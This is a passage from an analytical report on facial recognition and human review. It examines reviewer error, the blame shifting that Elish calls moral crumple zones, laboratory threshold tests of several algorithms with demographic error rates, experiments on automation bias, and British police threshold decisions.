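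Defenders of automation add that good software outperforms most people at matching strangers' faces. Experiments are needed to establish how far this holds for trained reviewers, but the consequences are easy to calculate. Suppose software raises 1,000 alerts, of which 970 are right and 30 wrong, and a reviewer who sees only the photographs judges 80 per cent of each kind correctly. She rejects 24 of the wrong alerts, along with 194 of the right ones. Her review does more harm than good unless a wrongful stop is at least eight times as bad as a miss. If half the alerts were wrong, the same reviewer would reject 400 wrong ones and 100 right ones, so her review would be worthwhile even if a wrongful stop were somewhat less serious than a miss. On this argument, organisations should remove reviewers as software improves, unless the reviewers have information that the software lacks.

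People can also undo what a machine got right. In 1979 a stuck valve drained cooling water from a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators misread the situation and shut them off, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. According to Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a local journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators hadn't intervened. Elish credits automation with making air travel significantly safer.

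Fraser Sampson, in *Is tech blaming making facial recognition a victim of its own success?*, applies a version of this argument to shops. Sampson is a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and a non-executive director of the facial recognition provider Facewatch. He writes that live systems register a possible match for a trained person to check, and don't accuse or arrest anyone. He thinks erroneous results are very rare and that the error is invariably human, because the people involved in the process are fallible. He compares the technology to a roadside breathalyser, which helps an officer decide what to do next, and he worries that blaming technology lets the organisations that use it escape responsibility.

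Sampson gives no figures for how often the errors are human, and the claim depends partly on how one counts. If a person checks every alert, every wrongful stop involves a human mistake, even when the software raised a false alert first. The breathalyser comparison also leaves out that a shopper gets no second test if the guard simply looks at the same two photographs, whereas a driver's roadside result can, as Sampson notes, lead to a separate evidential sample. Sampson doesn't propose removing the guard, but the belief that people cause nearly all the errors is an obvious reason to consider it.

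### The reviewer as a place to put the blame

Elish points out that "human error" usually means an error by the operator, not by the people who designed the system. The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct display of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and made bad decisions based on that misleading information. Plant managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Much of the press coverage still blamed the operators.

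Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and an operator with limited control can absorb blame in a way that protects the technology. Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they responded wrongly. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not on that aircraft. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so any failure after that can only count as the pilot's. Calling face recognition a "decision aid" can have the same effect, because whoever accepted the alert is then to blame for any wrongful stop.

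Operators don't always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered none. The press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technician couldn't have known about the fault, and partly because investigators had months to find it before the story became public.

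Green makes a related argument after surveying 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies also make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. His example from facial recognition is Detroit, where the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the software.

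This is why some argue that nominal review can be worse than none, and in some circumstances it is. Suppose a police force would accept 100 false alerts a year without a reviewer but, reassured by having one, loosens the threshold and accepts 200. If the reviewer catches a fifth of them, police wrongly stop 160 people instead of 100. If the threshold stays where it was, the same reviewer prevents 20 wrongful stops. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then obtain public approval before adopting it. He doesn't want to solve the problem simply by removing human oversight.

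### Five jobs, and how to tell whether anyone does them

That evidence is hard to produce while "human review" refers to several different jobs. A reviewer may be there to catch errors, use outside facts, give reasons, grant exceptions or bear responsibility, and success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another.

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch errors by mixing image pairs with known answers into their normal work. It has to count both the false matches they reject and the true ones they keep, because someone tossing a coin would reject about half the false matches. The rejection rate alone is hard to interpret, since a reviewer who accepts everything may be inattentive or working with excellent software.

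If reviewers use outside facts, there should be evidence of it, such as a prison record that an officer checked before making a stop. A stronger test would be to give reviewers two very similar faces and a file that rules out the match, and see whether they reject the match. If the Western Australian commissioner's account of the nine false alerts is right, looking at the faces didn't keep officers from stopping those people, but talking to them after the stop probably prevented arrests.

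Reasons should refer to the particular case and reach the person in time to challenge them. "An officer reviewed and confirmed the match" could be written about any confirmed match, so it doesn't explain why the officer confirmed this one. Better evidence of human judgment would be written reasons that change with the facts and hearings that people with good evidence sometimes win. If nobody ever wins, the hearing officers may, as Citron fears, be presuming that the computer is right.

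A reviewer makes an exception by accepting the match but deciding not to act on it, as with the father at the hospital. The organisation should count exceptions separately from rejected matches so that it doesn't mistake mercy for the correction of an error. It also needs to compare who receives exceptions in similar circumstances. If officers make them mainly for people who resemble themselves, the review has introduced the prejudice that defenders of automation warn about.

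A signature is weak evidence that anyone bears responsibility. Before the system goes live, an outsider could ask the person who signed how often it raises false alerts and whether they have the power to switch it off. After a wrongful stop, the outsider could check who compensated the victim and whether anyone reconsidered the threshold, the watchlist or the camera's position. If the organisation disciplines the guard each time but changes none of these, the guard is taking the blame for the system's failures.

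## Laboratory tests of algorithms at different thresholds

Street trials like Western Australia's can count false matches but not missed ones, because nobody knows how many listed people walked past unrecognised. In a technology test, the testers know who is in every picture, so they can count both kinds of error at any threshold and for each group of people.

### How a technology test works

The testers photograph volunteers several times and mix one picture of each into a large database of other people. They then search for every volunteer twice, once with the volunteer's picture in the database and once without it. The first search tests whether the algorithm finds the volunteer. In the second, anyone returned above the threshold is a false positive. The testers keep all the scores and calculate afterwards what results each threshold would have produced.

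The National Physical Laboratory has run four algorithms on one collection of British images, gathered in the summer of 2022. The 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Staff took custody-style portraits and also took snapshots indoors and outdoors with phones and ordinary cameras. The volunteers added selfies. London's Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 other people, including roughly 30,000 pictures each of Asian, Black and white women and men. Equal groups make differences between them easier to detect, but no police database has this balance.

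### Cognitec: moving the threshold moved the disparity

In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's test of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the software used for face searches of the Police National Database. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with a true match in the database and 3,914 without. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in all but three of the 3,513. The next table shows the results with a threshold.

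| Threshold | Found: all | Asian | Black | White | False positives: all | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
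| 0.70 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

At 0.80 the software found nearly everyone, whatever their ethnicity, but its false positives fell very unevenly. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. At 0.90 the false positives disappeared and a gap opened in the misses instead. The software now failed to find 13 per cent of Black subjects, 9 per cent of white subjects and 2 per cent of Asian subjects. Black men, who had hardly any false positives at 0.80, did worst of all at 0.90, with 17 per cent missed. (The difference between Black men and Black women at that setting could just about be chance.)

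These disparities harm different people. In a search after a crime, a false positive affects somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the picture. A miss may help a guilty person and harm the victim. But police also use these searches to identify missing and dead people, and then a miss harms the person in the picture or their family. So there is no obvious way to add up the two disparities and pick the threshold with the smaller total. Still, the 0.85 setting looks like a fair compromise on these images, since it found 97.4 per cent of people and kept false positives for Black women to 1.2 per cent.

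Police appear to have chosen a looser threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary*, the software finds the true match in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 and below reach that rate. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs raised the threshold and then reversed the decision, and that officials refuse to say what it is now.

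They also report that the software produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women at certain settings. That matches the rates at a threshold of 0.80, which are 9.9 and 0.1 per cent. The standard error of the second rate is as large as the rate itself, so the true ratio could be far from 100, although the evidence that the gap is large is much firmer.

The National Physical Laboratory also looked at who appears at the top of the list when the person sought isn't in the database. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, 37 per cent of the wrong top candidates were Black women and 4 per cent were white men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to resemble police arrests, Black women made up 9 per cent and white men 29 per cent. The wrong candidate usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture, so whom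 the police search for can affect these shares more than the algorithm's bias does.

Cognitec has since updated the product, and its marketing manager told Biometric Update that later versions are more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The laboratory tested version 5.5 because that is the version police had.

### NEC and Corsight on live video

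For live recognition, the laboratory sent its volunteers through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Staff scanned each volunteer's barcode badge after every walk past the cameras, recording about 4,000 passes. The laboratory saved the video and later replayed it through NEC's software and Corsight Apollo 4. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the NEC results, and the Corsight results came out in March 2026. Both runs used a watchlist of nearly 180,000 faces, far longer than those police use, to produce enough errors to count.

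| False positive rate | NEC threshold | NEC found | Corsight threshold | Corsight found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1.2% | 0.56 | 94% | 45 | 94% |
| about 0.5% | 0.58 | 88% | 50 | 92% |
| about 0.2% | 0.60 | 85% | 55 | 89% |
| 0.05% | 0.62 | 82% | 60 | 87% |
| none seen | 0.64 | 79% | 63 | 83% |

At matching false positive rates, Corsight's algorithm finds slightly more people than NEC's at the stricter settings. This small lead is weak evidence that Corsight's algorithm is better, because Mansfield raised the share of people NEC's algorithm found at a threshold of 0.60 from 85 to 89 per cent just by letting the software accept less clear faces, which also produced a few more false positives.

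It is easy to confuse different algorithms' scales, as Essex Police did. The force uses Corsight but said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* that this figure came from the NEC test. If 0.6 meant 60 on Corsight's scale, the later test suggests it was a reasonable setting, but nobody could have known that from NEC's results.

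Both algorithms gave Black volunteers more false positives at low thresholds. With NEC at 0.56, the 33 volunteers who set off a false alert included 22 Black people and 3 white people, although Black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the passes. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible. With Corsight at 45, the false positive rate was 5 per cent for Black women and zero for white women. Raising the threshold had opened a gap between ethnic groups in Cognitec's misses, but it didn't do so with Corsight. At 63, Corsight found 85 per cent of Asian, 84 per cent of Black and 81 per cent of white volunteers, and the differences were not statistically significant.

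The National Physical Laboratory judged Corsight's algorithm equitable at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, because the differences between groups weren't significant. Only three volunteers had false alerts at that threshold, two of them Black and one Asian. Three people are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference, so the result is weak evidence that the groups face equal risks.

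Whether the laboratory considers the system equitable also depends on the length of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory expects a false alert for about 1 in 370 Black women if the list has 18,000 faces, and 1 in 3,700 if it has 1,800. Police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000, so it called the first arrangement inequitable and the second equitable. The shorter list reduces false alerts for every group but leaves the ratio between groups unchanged.

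The official accounts leave out some of these results. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) tells the public that neither of two studies found evidence of the algorithm disproportionately misidentifying people. That is true of the laboratory's results at thresholds of 55 and above, but not at 50 and below. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* lists 63, 55 and 50 as the thresholds considered, but gives results only for 63 and 55.

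Street conditions also strongly affected how often the software missed people. On the most crowded day of the NEC test, the software found 91 per cent of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres and 77 per cent of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them.

### Idemia: room for a threshold

The Home Office has chosen Idemia's algorithm for a new national matching service. On the still photographs used to test Cognitec's algorithm, it made no errors at thresholds from 3052 to 3981, so there was no disparity between groups in that range either. The National Physical Laboratory also reports differences outside that range. At 2010, the false positive rate was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, though the differences by ethnicity and sex weren't significant. At 7727, the software found 97.4 per cent of Asian subjects and 92.5 per cent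 of Black subjects, a significant difference.

Idemia's algorithm still scores groups differently, but it has a wider range of error-free thresholds than other algorithms, so the operator can choose one where the differences have no effect. With worse pictures, the operator may again have to choose which disparity to accept.

NEC's software also did very well on still photographs. Excluding a pair of identical twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653, and only 13 of about 4,000 true matches scored lower. With a threshold just above 0.653, the software would have found about 99.7 per cent of people with no false positives, compared with 79 per cent on live video at 0.64. Accuracy differed far more between posed photographs and a crowded pavement than between vendors.

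Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* reports "no demographic performance variation" for NEC's retrospective searches. The laboratory tested these searches without a threshold and counted only whether the right person ranked first, which happened every time. Scores between strangers did vary by demographic group, and 11 of the 17 volunteers whose faces scored 0.56 or more against a stranger's were Black.

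### NIST's larger tests

NIST tests many more algorithms on far bigger databases, both with and without a threshold. A vendor's success rate measured without a threshold cannot be used to predict how an unstaffed gate would perform.

In July 2024, NEC's software missed 0.15 per cent of people who were in the database, with false positives in one search in 1,000, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had come top in NIST's latest identification benchmark. This is the company's own account, and a buyer can't tell from a ranking how many errors to expect.

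To measure how false positives differ between groups, NIST fixes each algorithm's threshold and compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Its table of results dates from March 2025. NIST attributes false positives mainly to real similarity between faces. They occur even in pristine images, so better cameras alone won't remove them.

In 2019 NIST found that most algorithms performed differently across groups. When it searched 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). But some algorithms didn't show this pattern, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate. The British results are fairly consistent with this, since Idemia's algorithm was the most accurate on still images and the easiest to set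 to a fair threshold.

### The Rekognition dispute

Thresholds became a public issue in 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At the default setting of 80 per cent, the software wrongly matched 28 members, and people of colour were over-represented among them. Amazon objected that 80 per cent was the wrong setting for police work and recommended 99 per cent. It reported no false matches in its own comparison at that setting.

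Amazon was right that the ACLU had used a setting unsuited to identifying suspects, but that setting was the default. Amazon's reply was incomplete, because the test searched for people who weren't in the database and so couldn't reveal misses. Raising the threshold can only improve the results of such a test, but Cognitec's results at 0.90 show that it may also cause more misses.

### Pictures, databases and people the tests leave out

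The British photographs were much better than most pictures of suspects. Photographers generally took another shot if the first was blurred or the volunteer's eyes were shut. The laboratory also took each volunteer's pictures over a day or two, so the tests can't show how well the software works on a ten-year-old custody photograph. For live recognition, the laboratory asked volunteers not to look down at their phones, and every test day was bright and sunny.

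Watchlist images also vary in quality. About 2,000 of the custody photographs supplied for the NEC test failed to enrol at the default settings, some because they showed a profile, and the laboratory left them out. Mansfield notes that poor watchlist images tended to cause more false alerts in earlier deployments. A force that loosens its settings to include such images can't rely on the published rates.

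The Police National Database differs even more from the test, with about a hundred times as many faces and a very different mix of demographic groups. If its photographs follow the arrest figures that the laboratory used, about 69 per cent show white men and 1 per cent show Black women. A search for a white man would then compare his face with about 440 times as many white men as in the test, and a search for a Black woman would compare hers with about six times as many Black women. At the same threshold, false positives would probably be more common for everyone, and the gap between groups could be quite different from that in the table.

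None of the four tests included an operator. The Home Office says that its two-person review of matches reduces the risk that bias in Cognitec's software will lead to an investigation of the wrong person. The laboratory excluded that review from its work, so its results neither support nor contradict the claim.

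## Experiments on people who check face matches

Most people can recognise a friend in a poor snapshot, but comparing photographs of strangers is much harder. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 300 untrained people judged 89.9 per cent of pairs correctly in the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses sharp, front-facing portraits, with both pictures of a person taken in the same session. On the Kent Face Matching Test, which uses pictures taken in different months with varied poses and lighting, the figure was 66 per cent. Checking faces for a living doesn't necessarily make people better at it. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes a 2014 test in which passport officers averaged the same as untrained people, with individual officers scoring from 57 to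 95 per cent.

### Catching false matches without seeing the verdict

Reviewers at work see harder pairs of strangers than these tests contain, because the software has already rejected the pairs that don't look alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) reproduced that selection in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. They ran good portraits of 2,087 people through four commercial algorithms and found the thresholds at which each had a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These thresholds divide the false matches into three bands, and they took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each band. They also took the three lowest-scoring pairs of photos of the same person above the strictest threshold.

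The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each rated the 12 pairs from one algorithm on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The reviewers had no time limit, and nobody told them what the software had decided. The analysis counted "not sure" as "different".

| Band of false match rates | False matches accepted | False matches caught | Sensitivity (d′) |
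|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell true pairs from false ones, whichever answer they lean towards, and zero means guessing. (The acceptance rate in the middle row follows from the published figures for sensitivity and leaning.)

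At the strictest setting, where the lookalikes were the most convincing in the study, untrained people still detected about 79 per cent of false matches, down from about 91 per cent. Their mistakes more than doubled, from 8.5 to 21 per cent. The data don't support the statement in the paper's discussion that detection "dropped by more than half".

Participants did worse on true pairs, recognising only 67 per cent. These were the hardest true pairs for the software too, but it had scored every one of them higher than every false pair, so its scores separated the two kinds perfectly.

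Results also differed between algorithms. In the strictest band, the published figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17 per cent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24 per cent from a third and 29 per cent from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how easily people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, as well as how many it makes. That's sensible advice, but the evidence for ranking these four products is weak, because there were only three pairs per algorithm in each band and using 801 reviewers doesn't make up for so few faces.

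### What is left after software and reviewer

For a person at risk of a wrongful match, the important number is how many false matches get past both the software and the reviewer. If the software makes ten million comparisons of different people at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, of which 9,000 are in the lowest band, 900 in the middle band, 90 in the highest and 10 above all three. If reviewers accept the shares in the table, they let through 765 from the lowest band, about 94 from the middle and about 19 from the highest. The study didn't test matches above the three bands, but if reviewers also accept 21 per cent of those, they let through about two more.

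| False match rate of the software | False matches in ten million comparisons | Left after review | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 880 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 115 | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 21 | 79% |

Software and reviewer together have a false match rate of roughly 9 in 100,000 at the loosest setting and 2 in a million at the strictest. If reviewers accepted all ten of the untested pairs, the rate at the strictest setting would be closer to 3 in a million. Reviewers become less effective as the threshold rises, but the total number of false matches still falls about fortyfold. An organisation that loosened its threshold to make its reviewers look more effective would wrongly match more people.

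The table shows that adding one of this study's untrained reviewers at the loosest setting leaves about 880 false matches, slightly fewer than the 1,000 left by tightening the threshold tenfold without a reviewer. But tightening the threshold loses far fewer true matches. The algorithms rejected at most 10 true pairs in 1,000 at any of these settings, while the reviewers rejected 33 per cent. Reviewers would probably reject fewer ordinary true pairs, but even on the easy Glasgow test people rejected 8 per cent, or 80 in 1,000.

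With good portraits, such as those taken at a passport gate, a stricter threshold therefore seems better than having a person check the same two pictures. With poor pictures, it may not be. On live video, tightening the threshold on NEC's system until the false positives disappeared cut the share of people it found from 94 to 79 per cent.

These calculations assume that reviewers at work would do as well as the volunteers, but they could do better or worse. The volunteers saw the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so the average false match should be easier to spot than the ones they saw. But pictures at work are often worse, and three quarters of the volunteers' pairs showed different people, which probably made the volunteers more likely to judge that a pair didn't match.

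Police watchlists also need stricter settings than any in the study. The National Physical Laboratory projects that Corsight, with a watchlist of 1,800 faces, would raise a false alert for one passer-by in 57,000, or about one false match per 100 million comparisons. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to be worse at checking matches at such settings, but their collection of faces was too small to provide the pairs needed to test this.

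### When people know what the software decided

At most real checkpoints, the reviewer knows the algorithm's verdict because it is the reason the pair is on her screen. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how knowing a verdict affects people's judgments. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of faces on paper, half of them showing the same person, and excluded 33 people who had misjudged famous faces. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label with each pair, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer for one group and from a human for another. The labels were right half the time.

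| Label on the pair | Different people accepted as the same | True pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 73 to 75 per cent. The volunteers could tell the faces apart about equally well with or without labels, but a "same person" label lowered the resemblance they required before agreeing that the faces matched. The labels shifted the average rating by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Labels from a person and from a computer had the same effect, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's judgment (18 per cent) than a computer's (8 per cent).

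This is modest automation bias. The clear difference is between the two labels. The margins of error for "same person" and no label overlap slightly, so showing a match verdict could do less extra harm than the gap between 19 and 25 per cent suggests. Fysh and Bindemann (*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, 2018) had already found in three experiments that people were less accurate on wrongly labelled pairs. An algorithm's verdict influences people more when the task is harder, as Barragan, Howard and colleagues (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, 2022) found with masked faces.

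Carragher and Hancock used the output of a real neural network rather than labels that are wrong half the time, which imitate modern software poorly. The network had classified all 168 pairs in their test correctly, so they reversed its answer on the pairs closest to its threshold to create some errors. Participants judged half the pairs alone and the other half with the network's answer on screen. The effect size in the last column, Cohen's d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Values above 0.8 usually count as large.

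| Accuracy of the software alone | What participants knew | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | verdict and the software's accuracy | 75.5% | 83.5% | 0.90 |
| 97.6% | the same, plus a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 1.46 |
| 92.9% | verdict and the software's accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% | 1.00 |
| 92.9% | verdict, and that it was right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% | 0.73 |
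| 54.8% | verdict and the software's accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% | no significant change |
| 54.8% | verdict, and that it was right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% | no significant change |

Good software helped people a lot, and bad software did them no measurable harm, even when they didn't know it was bad. In the first experiment, people could have scored 97.6 per cent by copying the software without looking at the faces, but on average they scored 14 percentage points lower.

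Participants overruled many of the software's correct answers and also accepted wrong ones. In the first experiment, accuracy fell by about 15 points on the pairs of different people that the software wrongly labelled as the same person, though there were only two such pairs. In the last experiment, one version of the software made mistakes only on the pairs that people find easiest to judge unaided, but the participants who used it often failed to correct those mistakes.

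Reviewers can lower overall accuracy and still be worth having where a false match does much more harm than a missed one, because overall accuracy counts both errors equally. The researchers also decided how many errors the software would make, so the gap in accuracy between the team and the software alone partly reflects that choice.

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, repeated the exercise with 160 people on a newer test. Participants scored 82 per cent alone and 91 per cent with the software's help, while the software alone scored 95 per cent. Those who said beforehand that they trusted the software gained a median of 10 points, compared with 6.25 for those who didn't. The larger gain doesn't show that they were better reviewers, because when software is right 95 per cent of the time, anyone who copies it more often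 will score higher, even if they never catch a mistake. Only 12 of the 160 expected their involvement to improve on the software's accuracy.

### When false matches are rare

In most of these experiments, half the pairs showed different people, whereas at a border almost everybody holds their own passport. People miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people missed a quarter of mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly half when only a tenth were.

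One study used 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people, and an algorithm that got every pair right. Participants knew that the algorithm had been over 99.9 per cent accurate before, but none of the 110 people who saw its output got every pair right themselves. One group saw the similarity score and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but those who saw only the verdict were more likely to say "match" and made more errors on the mismatched pairs. People who saw scores adjusted their confidence less when a score was close to the threshold, which is reasonable.

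Earlier, Carragher and Hancock found no significant benefit from adding a score, but their participants could answer only "same" or "different", so a change in confidence wouldn't have shown up. A score is probably more useful than a verdict alone for pairs near the threshold, but it can't help anyone spot a false match that scores high.

### Choosing from a list

Checking candidate lists is harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues used real passport photographs and commercial software that returned the eight faces most like the one being checked. According to Carragher and Hancock, participants picked the right person on 45 per cent of the lists that included him, and correctly said that nobody matched on 45 per cent of those that didn't. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better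 than students. White, Dunn and colleagues concluded that anyone estimating how well a whole system works should halve the software's benchmark score.

That rule of thumb is out of date, because the software of 2015 was much less accurate than today's. In the National Physical Laboratory's recent test of Cognitec, the right person came first in all but 3 of 3,513 searches, so an examiner who always picked the top face would almost always have been right. But better software doesn't help when the right person isn't on the list, and it may fill such lists with closer lookalikes. A 2018 study that Carragher and Hancock cite found that both novices and professional reviewers made more mistakes as the list of candidates grew longer.

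Information shown with the faces can also change how similar they look. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a picture of a supposed criminal with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores in one search and biographical details in the other. Participants thought that the candidate with the high score, or with details suggesting guilt, looked most like the criminal. They also misidentified the candidate with the incriminating details most often. An officer who reads a suspect's record before comparing the faces may sincerely see a resemblance that they would not have seen otherwise.

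### Review designs that the experiments favour

Together, the experiments favour using trained reviewers, giving them enough time, having them record their own judgment before they see the software's answer, and mixing known false matches in with the real cases. The evidence is much stronger for some of these measures than for others.

There is good evidence that training helps if it is the specialised training given to forensic examiners. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, forensic examiners scored 90 per cent on a difficult test with pairs of pictures, against 82 per cent for students. On candidate lists, examiners scored 69 per cent, which means they were wrong on almost a third, and students scored 46 per cent. Seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability, scored 97 per cent on the pairs and 76 per cent on the lists, though the differences between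 them and the examiners could be due to chance. An organisation might therefore gain as much from testing applicants as from training them.

Even forensic experts are unreliable at matching faces in poor images. Merino and colleagues describe an experiment in which experts' accuracy fell from at least 94 per cent on the best images to about half on the worst. In their own study, untrained people compared a sharp portrait with one that had only 10 pixels between the eyes. They were right 50.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance, yet their confidence averaged 77 per cent. With 5 pixels, their accuracy was 35.9 per cent and their confidence barely dropped. A reviewer's confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that a match on a poor image is correct, and it would be safer to set a minimum image quality below which nobody may confirm a match.

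People rely more on face matching software when they have less time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants said whether the faces matched, saw the answer from software that was 92.3 per cent accurate, and then answered again. The software improved their accuracy most when they had the least time. When the software was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three viewing times. An earlier version of the experiment with an easier test showed the same pattern, but the effects weren't statistically significant.

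That experiment also shows the limits of a blind first judgment. Participants answered before they saw the verdict, but some still abandoned correct answers when the verdict was wrong. Recording the first answer helps only if the organisation uses it, for example by sending every disagreement to another person who sees neither answer. Earlier cases can also influence the first answer. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, people's unaided answers drifted towards "match" as the session went on. People who never saw any software output leaned that way to a similar extent, so the shortage of mismatches alone may have caused the drift.

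A better use of a blind judgment is to combine it with the software's score, a method called fusion. Carragher and Hancock report that Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that combining independent human and machine judgments can be more accurate than using either alone. In the strictest band of the study by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers said "same" to 67 per cent of true pairs and 21 per cent of false ones. A "same" was therefore about 3.2 times as likely for a true pair as for a false one, and a "different" about 0.42 times as likely. These figures are called likelihood ratios, and they show how much a reviewer's judgment should change the estimate based on the software's score. Suppose that score makes a match 67 per cent likely to be right. If these rates apply, a reviewer's "same" raises that to 86 per cent, and her "different" lowers it to 46 per cent. Her judgment is evidence,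 but it isn't strong enough to decide the match alone, and a rule that always follows it discards most of the information in the software's score.

Fusing human and software judgments helps only if people and software make different mistakes, and there is some sign that they do. Carragher and Hancock compared their network's similarity scores with how often people judged each pair correctly and found a correlation of 0.56 for true pairs but only −0.27 for pairs of strangers. People and software therefore agree only loosely about which strangers look alike. But the algorithms in the 2018 work are old, and fusion can't improve accuracy on pictures where the software no longer makes errors. Howard and colleagues propose that a third party could combine the two judgments, but didn't test this.

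Mixing in known false matches is a way to test reviewers, but the argument that it would also help them catch more false matches is indirect. If people miss more false matches when they rarely see one, showing them more should help. None of the experiments here tested this. It would probably make reviewers readier to say "different" rather than better at telling faces apart, and they would reject more true matches. In the 2026 study, the volunteers who caught most of the false matches saw three false pairs for every true one, and they rejected a third of the true pairs.

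## Police records and inspections

The experiments on reviewers suggest that, with good portraits, a stricter threshold helps more than having a person check the same two pictures. In autumn 2024, British police tried a stricter threshold for searches of the Police National Database, but soon went back to the looser one and relied on people to catch its mistakes.

### Raised and lowered within weeks

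The Home Office commissioned tests of the database's Cognitec algorithm in winter 2023. Wilding and Boffey, who saw police documents, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the algorithm was more likely to suggest wrong matches when officers searched for women, Black people or anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, through which forces coordinate, then ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council restored the old threshold.

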